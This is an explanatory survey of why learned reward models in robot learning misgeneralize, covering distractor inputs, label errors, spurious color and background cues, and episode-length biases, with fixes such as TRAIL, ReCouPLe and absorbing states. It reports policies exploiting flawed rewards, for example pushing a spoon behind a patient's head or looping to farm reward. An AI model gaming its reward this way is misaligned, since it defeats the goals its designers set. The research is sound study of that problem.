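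In Feeding, let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimeters. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows, while the learned reward falls as d grows. In every successful recording, the spoon approaches from in front of the face, where d is positive and the two rewards are identical. Both are −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward, −|d|, is −10, but the learned reward, −d, is +10. The learned reward is therefore higher for moving the spoon into or behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. Its gradient stayed nearly constant, whereas a sound reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passes the mouth.

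The reward learned for Itch Scratching put spurious weight on the motion commands for two of the arm's joints. A robot trained on this reward kept its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in a circle. The recordings included other kinds of flailing, which the reward ranked below scratching, but not this one.

### Which conditions make it worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the setup one condition at a time. To measure how far each policy strayed from the recordings, they trained a classifier to tell recorded steps from steps the policy took, and used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two. The divergence is zero when both sets of steps have the same distribution and grows as they differ, so a larger value means that the policy spends more of its time in situations the labels don't cover.

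| Task | Change to the setup | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Remove the distractor features | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Feeding | Add label errors, with distractors present | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding | Add label errors, with distractors removed | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Feeding | Leave the food out of the reward's inputs | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Itch Scratching | Remove the distractor features | 18.7 | 8.6 |
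| Itch Scratching | Add an input that marks a successful scratch | 15.6 | 8.6 |

The divergence is only a rough guide to how well a policy does. In Reacher with the largest dataset, for instance, label errors lowered the divergence slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7. Subtracting an estimate of the divergence from the reward did not fix the problem, and neither did collecting new labels on the policy's own runs.

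Because the true rewards are formulas, Tien and colleagues knew exactly which inputs were distractors, meaning inputs the true reward doesn't depend on. Reacher had 8 among its 13 inputs: the angles of the two joints (each as a sine and a cosine), their angular velocities and the coordinates of the target. Removing all 8 improved the policy dramatically. When only some were removed, performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. Removing the distractors also slightly raised accuracy on validation and test pairs, so the recordings contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, but too little for the network to learn to ignore them on its own.

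In Feeding, removing the 21 distractors did not help. The network's main error was in how it used the signed distance from spoon to mouth, and the spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature. Deleting other inputs could not fix that error. Even if someone knew which inputs mattered, giving the reward model only those inputs might not be enough, because it could still learn the wrong function of them.

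A larger network can represent more complicated rewards, including the true one, but it can also represent more wrong ones. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest. With 780 pairs, larger networks did worse, and validation accuracy reflected this. In other cases it did not, and by one measure of distance between rewards, a larger network matched the true reward better on the recordings but worse on the steps the policy later took.

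Tien and colleagues imitated annotators' mistakes by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always naming the better run. The training loss assumes errors of this kind, but they still led to worse policies, and adding more data made the problem worse. One reward with a validation accuracy of 0.995 trained a worse policy than another reward that had less data and a validation accuracy of 0.985.

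Noisy answers are more informative than error-free ones only when there are many of them about the same pair. Here each pair had a single label, so errors added no information. It is less clear why more data would hurt performance. Tien and colleagues suggest that the extra runs are more alike, so a larger share of the labels is wrong. But by their count, the share rose only from 2.73% with 7,140 pairs to 2.87% with 52,326, which seems too little to explain a drop in performance.

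Label errors and distractors made each other's effects worse. In Feeding, errors nearly tripled the divergence with distractors present but raised it by only about 15% without them. This may be because extra inputs give the reward model more ways to fit wrong labels.

**Causes missing from the inputs.** The standard inputs for the Feeding task do not include the food. An annotator who sees food fall off the spoon will mark the run down, but the reward model has to account for that judgment using only joint angles, spoon positions and motor commands. Policies trained on such a reward did badly. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. Policies did well when the reward's inputs covered everything that the true reward depends on.

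The learned reward put extra weight on one joint angle and two parts of the motor command, none of which matters for feeding. It also put too much weight on one coordinate of the gap between spoon and mouth, which does matter. Reinforcement learning on the true reward worked well even when the policy's inputs left out the food, because the simulator still counted the food when it computed the score. So a robot can learn to feed someone without tracking each piece of food, as long as its reward accounts for it. Tien and colleagues consider it an open problem to learn a good reward when some of the causes are unobservable, and one that actively collecting labels may not solve.

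A reward model can fail because the true reward is too complicated to learn. In the Itch Scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model more data, a larger network, no distractors, perfect labels and complete inputs, but a robot trained on the learned reward still did not learn to scratch. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the skin close enough to the itch, has moved at least a set distance from its last point of contact, and presses no harder than a set limit, so a tool resting motionless on the itch earns nothing for scratching. The inputs contained everything needed to compute this reward, including the tool's position and force one step earlier.

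Moving the tool helps only when it is on the itch, so the reward depends on a combination of inputs. But the gradients of the learned reward stayed roughly constant over the whole run, as if each input had a fixed value regardless of the others. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network settled on a few variables with a consistent correlation and never learned the combination. That fits the result on exclusive-or data, where a simple correlate suppressed a feature that no weighted sum can express. When they added one input that marks whether the robot had just performed a proper scratch, performance rose dramatically. But adding it meant specifying the hard part of the reward by hand, which learning from comparisons was supposed to make unnecessary.

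### How far the results reach

A program with access to the true reward produced all the labels, and its errors followed a formula. People's errors are less regular, so the noise experiments may well understate the effect of human labeling errors. The networks were small, and their inputs were short lists of measurements. A camera image can contain far more distractors, and they aren't separate, named inputs that researchers can delete. Each main result averages only three seeds.

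Tien and colleagues also selected their three main tasks because the fault occurs there, so the study doesn't estimate how common it is. A simple goal and enough data can produce a sound reward, as in HalfCheetah. But the experiments do establish that a reward can be highly accurate on held-out pairs and still train a nearly useless policy, and that this can happen even with perfect labels and complete inputs.

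Later studies mostly applied the idea in new settings instead of rerunning these tests. Chen and colleagues built six small grid worlds with deliberately built-in correlations. Hwang and colleagues used simulated robot manipulation from camera images, tying color to size in the training pairs and then swapping the colors. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same causal analysis to the reward models used to train language models, and contrast the assumptions needed for reliable generalization with how developers commonly collect preference data.

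### Other tests that a bad reward can pass

Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. The policy produces new runs, people compare them, the system updates the reward, and the policy trains on it again. If the robot ends up doing the task, its success can seem to confirm that the reward is right, just as high accuracy on held-out pairs can.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested that conclusion by freezing the reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labeling, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original policy did better but the new one did worse. They hypothesize that the comparisons from the longest runs came almost entirely from good behavior, so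 the reward had little data to guide a new policy from its initial random movements to good behavior. They did not find the same trend in their grid worlds.

One of those grid worlds has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy usually stayed there, so few of the comparisons included the outer room, and the network sometimes gave spuriously high rewards to places in it. Some new policies trained on these rewards ended up earning almost no true reward. Averaging the rewards from five networks removed these failures, because such errors partly cancel out, but made almost no difference to the original policy. Checking only the original policy would therefore have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

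Tien and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, where they learned a sound reward from a large collection of trajectories produced by an expert acting with every level of noise. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the range of behavior in the comparisons matters more than how good that behavior is.

A reward can pass a retraining test of one length and fail a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trains new policies from scratch on the corrected rewards. In a pandemic-control simulation, longer training improved the result. In a glucose-monitoring simulation, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward.

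Checking that task success doesn't fall during training can miss a bad reward, because success and a particular kind of failure can both become more common. In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's score increased both success and wrong-drawer failures. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The effect carried over to a physical arm, tested in 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's own measure of completion. Success still rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer.

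Robometer's score depends much more on whether a drawer opens than on which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored runs that opened the middle drawer above runs that opened the upper one. In a study that began from a different policy, Robometer ranked a wrong-drawer run above a success 63% of the time, even though it ranked successes above failures with 81% accuracy overall.

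A reward can also pass a test because of where the objects happen to be placed. In another task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of a similar red nearby. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in one position, whichever cube it was. With the decoy in that position, training raised the share of runs that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, the same training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to at least 84%.

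## When does a reward learn color or background?

A color image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, while the main experiments of Tien and colleagues used at most 42 per step. Most of the image shows things that don't matter for the task, such as the tabletop, the shadows and the paint on the robot, and no single number represents the lighting or the color of a box.

A reward learned by training a classifier to separate demonstrations from other behavior is especially likely to depend on color or background, because the classifier can use any visible difference between the two sets. If someone recorded the demonstrations in the morning and the other runs after dark, the reward may just be high for bright images. The robot can't change the lighting, so it would then earn about the same reward whatever it does.

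### What a classifier learned from robot images

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this fault in generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the policy keeps producing new runs for the classifier to separate from the demonstrations. Early on, the robot flails, so the classifier can tell the two apart by behavior alone. As the robot's behavior comes to resemble the demonstrations, the classifier has to rely more on whatever differences remain, such as overall brightness or the starting positions of objects. The reward then carries less and less information about the task, and the policy gets worse.

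Their main test case was a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube. People steered the arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations, and the classifier saw camera images. The standard method learned this task reasonably well, but it failed when Żołna and colleagues added two more blocks to the table, which the robot could ignore. The classifier had memorized the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Any image with a different layout had to come from the robot, so the classifier always identified the robot's images correctly, whether or not the robot lifted the cube.

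Two checks support this explanation. When the robot's training runs started from the same layouts as the demonstrations, so that layout could no longer distinguish the two, a version of the standard method did much better. The classifier was also tested on 25 new demonstrations that it had not been trained on. It scored the original demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified competent human demonstrations as the robot's own runs.

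General-purpose regularization can't remove this cue, because the classifier has to locate blocks in an image to tell whether the robot has lifted the right one. Strong regularization may even make things worse when the irrelevant feature is easier to use than the relevant one, as in the two-weight example.

In another test, the gripper was light in one set of recordings and dark in the other. This imitates how scratches and wear change a real robot's appearance after the demonstrations are recorded. The standard method got worse at lifting, even though the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

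Żołna and colleagues also measured what a policy can learn from a reward that depends entirely on such a cue. They gave every demonstration image a reward of 1 and every image from the robot's own runs a 0. On the plain lifting task, the policy still earned about half as much as the best method. It probably learned something because its training data included the rewarded demonstrations, which drew it toward the states they contain. With the extra blocks on the table, it earned less than 5 of a possible 200 points.

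### Using frames that show no behavior

Their remedy, TRAIL, uses images in which no one has done anything yet. In the first ten frames of a run, the arm has barely moved. If a classifier can tell from these frames whether they belong to a demonstration, it must be using something other than behavior. TRAIL therefore trains the classifier to maximize

$$G(\text{all frames}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; G(\text{early frames})$$

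where G is the usual objective, which is higher the better the classifier separates demonstrations from the robot's runs. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gets at least half of the early frames right and 0 otherwise. While it equals 1, training lowers the classifier's ability to separate early frames. Once accuracy drops below one half, the second term vanishes and training continues as usual.

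The same term acts against any cue visible in the first ten frames, such as a dark gripper, a shadow or an unusual block layout, so the researchers do not have to list the cues they want to exclude. Frames from a robot moving at random worked about as well, but they require extra recording. Performance was similar with 1 to 20 early frames and declined gradually beyond that, presumably because later frames start to show the task itself.

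TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on four tasks: lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block. It also solved lifting with the changed gripper and lifting with extra blocks. The constraint was only part of the reason. All of the stronger variants also ended a robot's run early once the classifier's score had stayed high for ten steps, which kept successful images rare among the robot's own data. Randomly distorting the training images also helped. With extra blocks on the table, the robot scored about 180 out of 200 points with both the constraint and the distortions, about 30 with only the distortions, about 10 with only the constraint, and about 5 with neither.

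The constraint can only remove cues that appear in its frames. For instance, if the demonstrator's hand entered the picture at the end of every demonstration, the first ten frames would look the same in both sets and the classifier could still use the hand. Żołna and colleagues leave the choice of frames to whoever knows the task, and argue that covering some of the irrelevant features is better than covering none.

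### Does the problem carry over to fixed recordings?

In the later offline method of Żołna and colleagues, the demonstrations and the unlabeled runs both stay fixed. This removes one part of the problem, because the unlabeled runs don't improve during training, so behavior separates the two sets as well at the end as at the start. But the classifier can still use any other difference between the sets, or memorize the few demonstrations. The researchers tried to prevent this by distorting the images and training on only half of the unlabeled runs.

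Adapting the early-frame constraint to this setting had mixed results. It raised the average return from 173 to 224 in a block-sliding task but lowered it from 232 to 178 in the banana-stacking task. The default version of the method, which uses a different correction and no early-frame constraint, had returns of 214 and 257, respectively.

A classifier that separated the piles perfectly by appearance would give every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every unlabeled frame a reward of 0, including frames from successful unlabeled runs. On the sliding task, a policy trained with this reward scored 58, while a policy that copied all the recorded actions without any reward scored 103.

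These experiments could not show how often appearance puts a classifier in that state. The demonstrations were a random sample of the successful runs in a single collection, recorded with the same simulated arm and cameras as the rest, so the piles had no systematic difference in lighting, background or gripper for the constraint to remove. A real project that combines new human demonstrations with old robot logs may well have several such differences.

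### Swapping the colors

Preference labels avoid the division into piles, but they don't record which visible difference decided the annotator's choice. Hwang and colleagues ran an experiment based on their example of the red and blue boxes. In each of four simulated tasks, the robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes on a table. Each training pair has one trajectory that handles the large cube and one that handles the small cube, and the first is always labeled as preferred. The large cube is always red in Pick and Pull, and always blue in Push and Place.

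In the image version, the researchers trained the reward model on camera images, using 500 pairs per task and the Bradley–Terry model. They measured its accuracy on new pairs, first with the training colors and then with the cube colors swapped. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Reward model | Cube colors | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | As in training | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
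| Trained on one task | Swapped | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Trained on all four tasks | Swapped | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |

A reward that depended on size would be equally accurate before and after the swap. One that could not tell the cubes apart would be right about half the time. A reward that depended only on color would reverse every answer, so its accuracy after the swap would be 1 minus its accuracy before. For Pick, this predicts 1 − 0.833 = 0.167, which equals the measured accuracy. For Pull, it predicts 0, and the measured accuracy is 0.053.

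Accuracy far below one half is therefore stronger evidence than accuracy near one half that the reward model learned the wrong feature. To be wrong on 95% of pairs, a reward model has to distinguish the two cubes reliably and give the higher score to the wrong one. If unfamiliar images merely confused the network, its accuracy would be closer to one half. The accuracy of 0.460 on Place is harder to interpret. Color may decide about half of the pairs and size the rest, or the networks trained with different seeds may have learned different features.

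The two worst results came from the two tasks where the large cube was red. Red may be easier for the network to use than blue, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show whether color is the reason.

Hwang and colleagues ran the same test on reward models that received the size, color and position of each cube as a list of numbers. Before the swap, both these models and the image models averaged at least 0.95 across the four tasks. After it, the models given lists averaged 0.81 and the image models averaged 0.32. Color is far more conspicuous than size in an image, but not in a list of numbers. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the image models also had half as many training pairs and longer trajectory segments.

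Backgrounds can have the same effect. In a task from the Meta-World simulator where the robot pushes a puck to a goal, the preferred runs all had a blue background and the others a gray one. In a second task, with a wall in the way, the colors were reversed. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's accuracy was 0.233 on the first task and 0.113 on the second. It had learned the background even though the runs also differed clearly in behavior. The preferred runs came from a scripted expert with a little random noise added to its actions, and the others came from the same expert with ten times as much noise.

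### Using a stated reason to split the score

An annotator who prefers the run with the large red box could also give a reason, such as "the cube is larger." ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses these reasons during reward learning.

1. A pretrained language model turns the description of the task into a list of numbers, θ, and the reason into another list of the same length, ψ. Both can be thought of as directions in a space with many dimensions. The language model stays fixed throughout.
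2. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a list of the same length, φ. The reward is the product φ·θ, which is high when the trajectory points in the same direction as the task description.
3. The method splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

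4. Each part multiplied by θ gives a share of the reward, and the two shares add up to the total. Training fits the Bradley–Terry model to the first share alone, so the part along the reason has to account for the annotator's choice.
5. A second loss keeps the other share from explaining the choice. In the stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, it penalizes any difference in that share between the two trajectories. In the looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, the difference along the reason only has to be larger than the difference in the rest.
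6. A third loss stops the part along the reason from taking over the whole reward, because the rest may hold useful information that the reason leaves out, such as whether the task is to push or to pull.

For example, in two dimensions, let the reason be ψ = (1, 0) and the task θ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the network gives the preferred trajectory φ = (2, 3) and the other one φ = (1, 0). Their rewards are 3.6 and 0.6, a gap of 3, so ordinary preference learning would give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.95, leaving little to correct. But only 0.6 of the gap lies along the reason, so ReCouPLe gives the choice a probability of just 0.65, and the remaining 2.4 adds a penalty. Training might move the two trajectories to (6, 5) and (1, 5), which keeps the gap at 3 but puts all of it along the reason.

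The split alone does not guarantee that the first share measures size. The language model has only processed text, so nothing ties its direction for "the cube is larger" to large cubes in images. If every training pair showed a large red cube, the network could place redness along that direction instead of size, and every loss would be just as low. But the same reason also appears in tasks where the large cube is blue, and there redness along the shared direction would give the wrong answer.

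Combining tasks helps even without reasons, as the last row of the table shows, since red no longer predicts the right cube in all of them. The fair comparison for ReCouPLe is therefore a model trained on the same four tasks without reasons. With images and swapped colors, the results were:

| Method, trained on all four tasks | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
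| Reasons used only in an extra loss | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

The second row is a baseline that also rewards the network for ranking the trajectories correctly along the reason, but does not constrain the rest of the score. It helps, but less than the full method.

With only two tasks, Pick and Push, the recovery was weaker. ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.707 on Pick and ReCouPLe-IC reached 0.433, against 0.167 without reasons. With two tasks, the network may still be able to learn a rule such as "red when there is a target sphere, blue when there is a target line", which fits all the training pairs. On the swapped backgrounds, ReCouPLe-IC raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.793 on the pushing task and from 0.113 to 0.900 on the task with the wall. Training on both tasks without reasons gave 0.367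 and 0.227.

### Which parts of the remedy matter

Hwang and colleagues ran their remaining checks on the version with lists of numbers. Without the second loss, mean accuracy after the swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726 with two tasks and from 0.878 to 0.745 with four. Dropping the third loss as well made little further difference. Accuracy with the original colors stayed at 0.977 or higher throughout, so an ordinary held-out test would not have detected the problem.

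Writing a reason for every comparison would take a lot of work, so the researchers also tried giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs and using ordinary preference learning for the rest. On Pick with swapped colors, ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.783, compared with 0.820 when every pair had a reason and 0.600 for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. On Place, it reached 0.940 whether a quarter of the pairs or all of them had reasons. A few reasons can affect what the model learns from the whole dataset because all pairs train the same network. The researchers did not repeat this test with images, where the color cue is much stronger.

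Adding more comparisons helped less without reasons. Increasing the number of pairs per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on swapped Pick from 0.573 to 0.693 without reasons and from 0.733 to 0.913 with ReCouPLe-EC. Using 16 differently worded sentences instead of one, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867, so the method does not depend on one phrase.

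Reasons made less difference when the cue was weak. With lists of numbers and four tasks, the model without reasons averaged 0.864 after the swap, compared with 0.878 for ReCouPLe-EC and 0.819 for ReCouPLe-IC.

A reward that ranks pairs accurately may still not produce good behavior. For the models that take lists of numbers as input, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to score stored runs in scenes with swapped colors, then trained policies on the scored runs. ReCouPLe's policies succeeded more often than those of the two baselines, most noticeably on Pick and Pull. Hwang and colleagues report no such test for the image models, which had the worst color confusion.

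After training on three related tasks, ReCouPLe-EC was also tested on a new one, picking up a puck and placing it. Its accuracy was 0.663, compared with 0.547 without reasons. The learned reward still misjudged about a third of the pairs, so it would be a weak guide for a robot.

All of these results come from simulation, and a program wrote the reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason always correctly named the one feature that mattered. In the Meta-World tasks, the program broke the true reward into components and sampled a reason according to how much each component favored the better run. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, or none at all, and Hwang and colleagues name this as a limitation. The tests with planted cues always combined tasks with opposite color pairings, so they do not show whether reasons would help a project whose large boxes are all red.

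### When the scene changes and nobody planted a cue

In robot projects, the recordings usually all share one look, and the lighting, camera or object changes later. Because the look doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, the training data teach the reward neither to depend on it nor to ignore it. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that imitation from video often fails when the demonstrations and the robot's surroundings differ in lighting, color or texture.

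In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered videos of successful runs without changing what the robot did, and measured how much the scores from three recent video-based rewards changed. Heavy lighting changes shifted the scores by 30 to 50% on simulated videos and 10 to 30% on real ones. Moving the camera shifted them by 43 to 60% on simulated videos and 10 to 61% on real ones. Scores from the reward they propose changed less, by 1.6% for lighting and 4.2% for the camera on real videos, but still by 19% and 24% on simulated ones.

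A visual change can alter a reward's scores without changing how it ranks runs, for example if dim light lowers every score by the same proportion. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the ranking on eight simulated tasks, using successful, partly successful and random runs. One of the rewards was ReWiND, a progress reward that they had trained on a large robot dataset and five demonstrations per task. Its rank correlation with the simulator's own reward was 0.53 in the original scenes, 0.45 when the objects had a different color and size, and 0.41 when the camera had turned by 30 degrees. The gap between its scores for successes and failures shrank much more, from 0.16 to 0.04 and 0.03 respectively, which leaves very little signal for a policy that trains on those scores.

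Xu and colleagues then used the same rewards to train a real robot arm to open a box. With the original box, the arm trained on ReWiND's reward succeeded in 8 of 20 trials after 20 minutes of practice and in all 20 after 40 minutes. With either of two new boxes, which had the same hinge but a different color, texture and size, it succeeded in none of 20 trials after 30 minutes. With the original box and the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, it succeeded in 2. The arm trained on their own reward, which uses the tracked movement of the objects instead of their appearance, succeeded in 18 and 17 trials with the new boxes and 15 with the turned camera.

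Here a real robot failed because its reward did not carry over to a box that looked different. The new boxes changed color, texture and size together, so the failure doesn't show which feature was responsible. It also doesn't show that ReWiND's reward favored the wrong behavior, as the color-swapped rewards did, because the arm would also be unable to learn in half an hour from a reward that gave nearly the same score to everything.

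## When does a reward learn episode length?

The length of a run, or *episode*, affects its total score because the total is a sum over steps. Unlike color and lighting, episode length isn't visible in a single camera image.

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. A learned reward gives 0.1 per step to a run that succeeds in 50 steps, 0.08 per step to a run in which the arm hovers near the cup until the time limit, and −0.1 per step to a run that ends early because the arm knocks the cup off the table.

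| Run | Steps | Reward per step | Total | Total after subtracting 0.2 from every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | −5 |
| Hovers until the time limit | 200 | 0.08 | 16 | −24 |
| Knocks the cup off the table | 10 | −0.1 | −1 | −3 |

The reward ranks the behaviors correctly step by step, but hovering earns the highest total. Discounting later rewards with γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, but hovering still has the higher total, at 6.9 against 3.9. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward at every step leaves the difference between any two steps unchanged, but gives the run that knocks the cup over the highest total. Adding a constant c to the reward changes the total of a T-step run by cT, so it can change which run has the highest total only if runs can differ in length.

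### The sign of a classifier's reward

In generative adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from a demonstration. Researchers then use one of several formulas to turn D into a reward.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with D, so they rank single steps identically. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, which favors long episodes (*survival bias*), and log D is always negative, which favors short ones (*termination bias*). The choice of formula therefore builds in a preference about episode length before training starts.

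*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a three-state task. In the demonstrations, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. A policy could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps in both sets of runs, so the best possible classifier gives it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrated steps but only a quarter of the policy's, so it gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The move back never occurs in a demonstration, so its reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the step back has no penalty and lets the agent collect the reward for the move from 1 to 2 again.

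*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that a perfect classifier does not prevent this. If the classifier gives a reward R for every demonstrated action and 0 for any other, an agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating earns γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it earns about 50R.

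On some tasks the same bias looks like successful learning. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, and its run ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues used no demonstrations and fixed D at 0.5, which made the reward 0.69 at every step. The resulting policy still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy demonstrations. A good score on Hopper with −log(1 − D) is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned anything about hopping.

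The bias hurts performance on tasks that call for speed. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. The policy trained with −log(1 − D) as the reward failed completely.

### Rewarding the time after the end

Standard methods implicitly assign a reward of 0 to all time after a run ends. This is the worst possible reward if all the others are positive and the best if they are all negative. Kostrikov and colleagues replace this 0 with a learned value.

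Their method, DAC, adds an *absorbing state*, a placeholder that a run enters when it ends and never leaves. The classifier receives an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all its other inputs are 0 there. DAC adds absorbing states to both the demonstrations and the policy's runs, and the classifier learns a reward for them as for any other state. If r_end is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state, the total from the last step T onward becomes

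$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; r_{\text{end}}$$

In effect every run now lasts forever, so the agent cannot get more steps by delaying the end. In the three-state example, suppose the classifier cannot distinguish the absorbing states of the two sets, so each step after the end earns 0.69. If the other rewards stay the same, the direct route earns 69.7 in total and the detour earns 69.0, because the direct route reaches the absorbing state two steps earlier.

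With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned from the same human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the third formula, log D − log(1 − D), also needs absorbing states, even though it can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier easily recognizes an untrained policy's steps, so most rewards are negative and the policy tends to learn to end its runs.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, checked the effect at a much larger scale, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of them, a run ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen it is holding, so better runs are longer. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on those tasks. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage, which suggests that much of it came from the bias toward long runs.

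### Endings that mean different things

An absorbing state does not record how the run ended, which matters if a run can end in failure as well as success. Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent has to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key and unlock a door on the way. In both, only reaching the goal ends a run before the time limit.

The other three grid worlds have misleading endings. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the run ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives the share of 60 test runs that succeeded.

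| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5, with no classifier training | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A constant penalty solves Empty without demonstrations, because success is the only quick way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, the same penalty makes the agent go to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time.

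DAC does no better than chance in GoToDoor. At γ = 0.99, the time after the episode ends has as much weight as 99 ordinary steps, and it is represented by the same input whichever door the agent opened. The reward for ending can therefore outweigh the reward for choosing the right door. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which discards old experience that the original would reuse, so the original might score differently.

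They call log D − log(1 − D) a *neutral* reward. If a perfect classifier gives R for a demonstrated action and −R for any other, looping gains nothing, because each wrong action cancels a right one. Ending the run the wrong way replaces the last R with −R. In the table, the neutral reward does far better than −log(1 − D), but it beats log D by only about two to seven runs out of 60 on the three grid worlds with misleading endings.

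The neutral reward also fails on some tasks that the positive one solves. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six simulated robots. On the walking and hopping robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral reward produced normalized returns of about 0, while the positive reward, −log(1 − D), produced at least 1.0. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose runs have a fixed length, all three formulas did about equally well.

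Wang and Li think the success of −log(1 − D) conflicts with the findings of Kostrikov and colleagues. But on every task where the formulas gave very different results, the run ends when the robot falls, so a bias toward long runs helps. They did not test a task like block-reaching, where the robot should finish quickly.

### Why researchers fix the length

If a run ends when the robot falls, the ending gives information about the task. The documentation of imitation, a library for imitation and reward learning, gives the example of CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole and the run ends when the pole tips over. A learner can solve it by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Absorbing states let all algorithms exploit this information equally, but they do not remove it.

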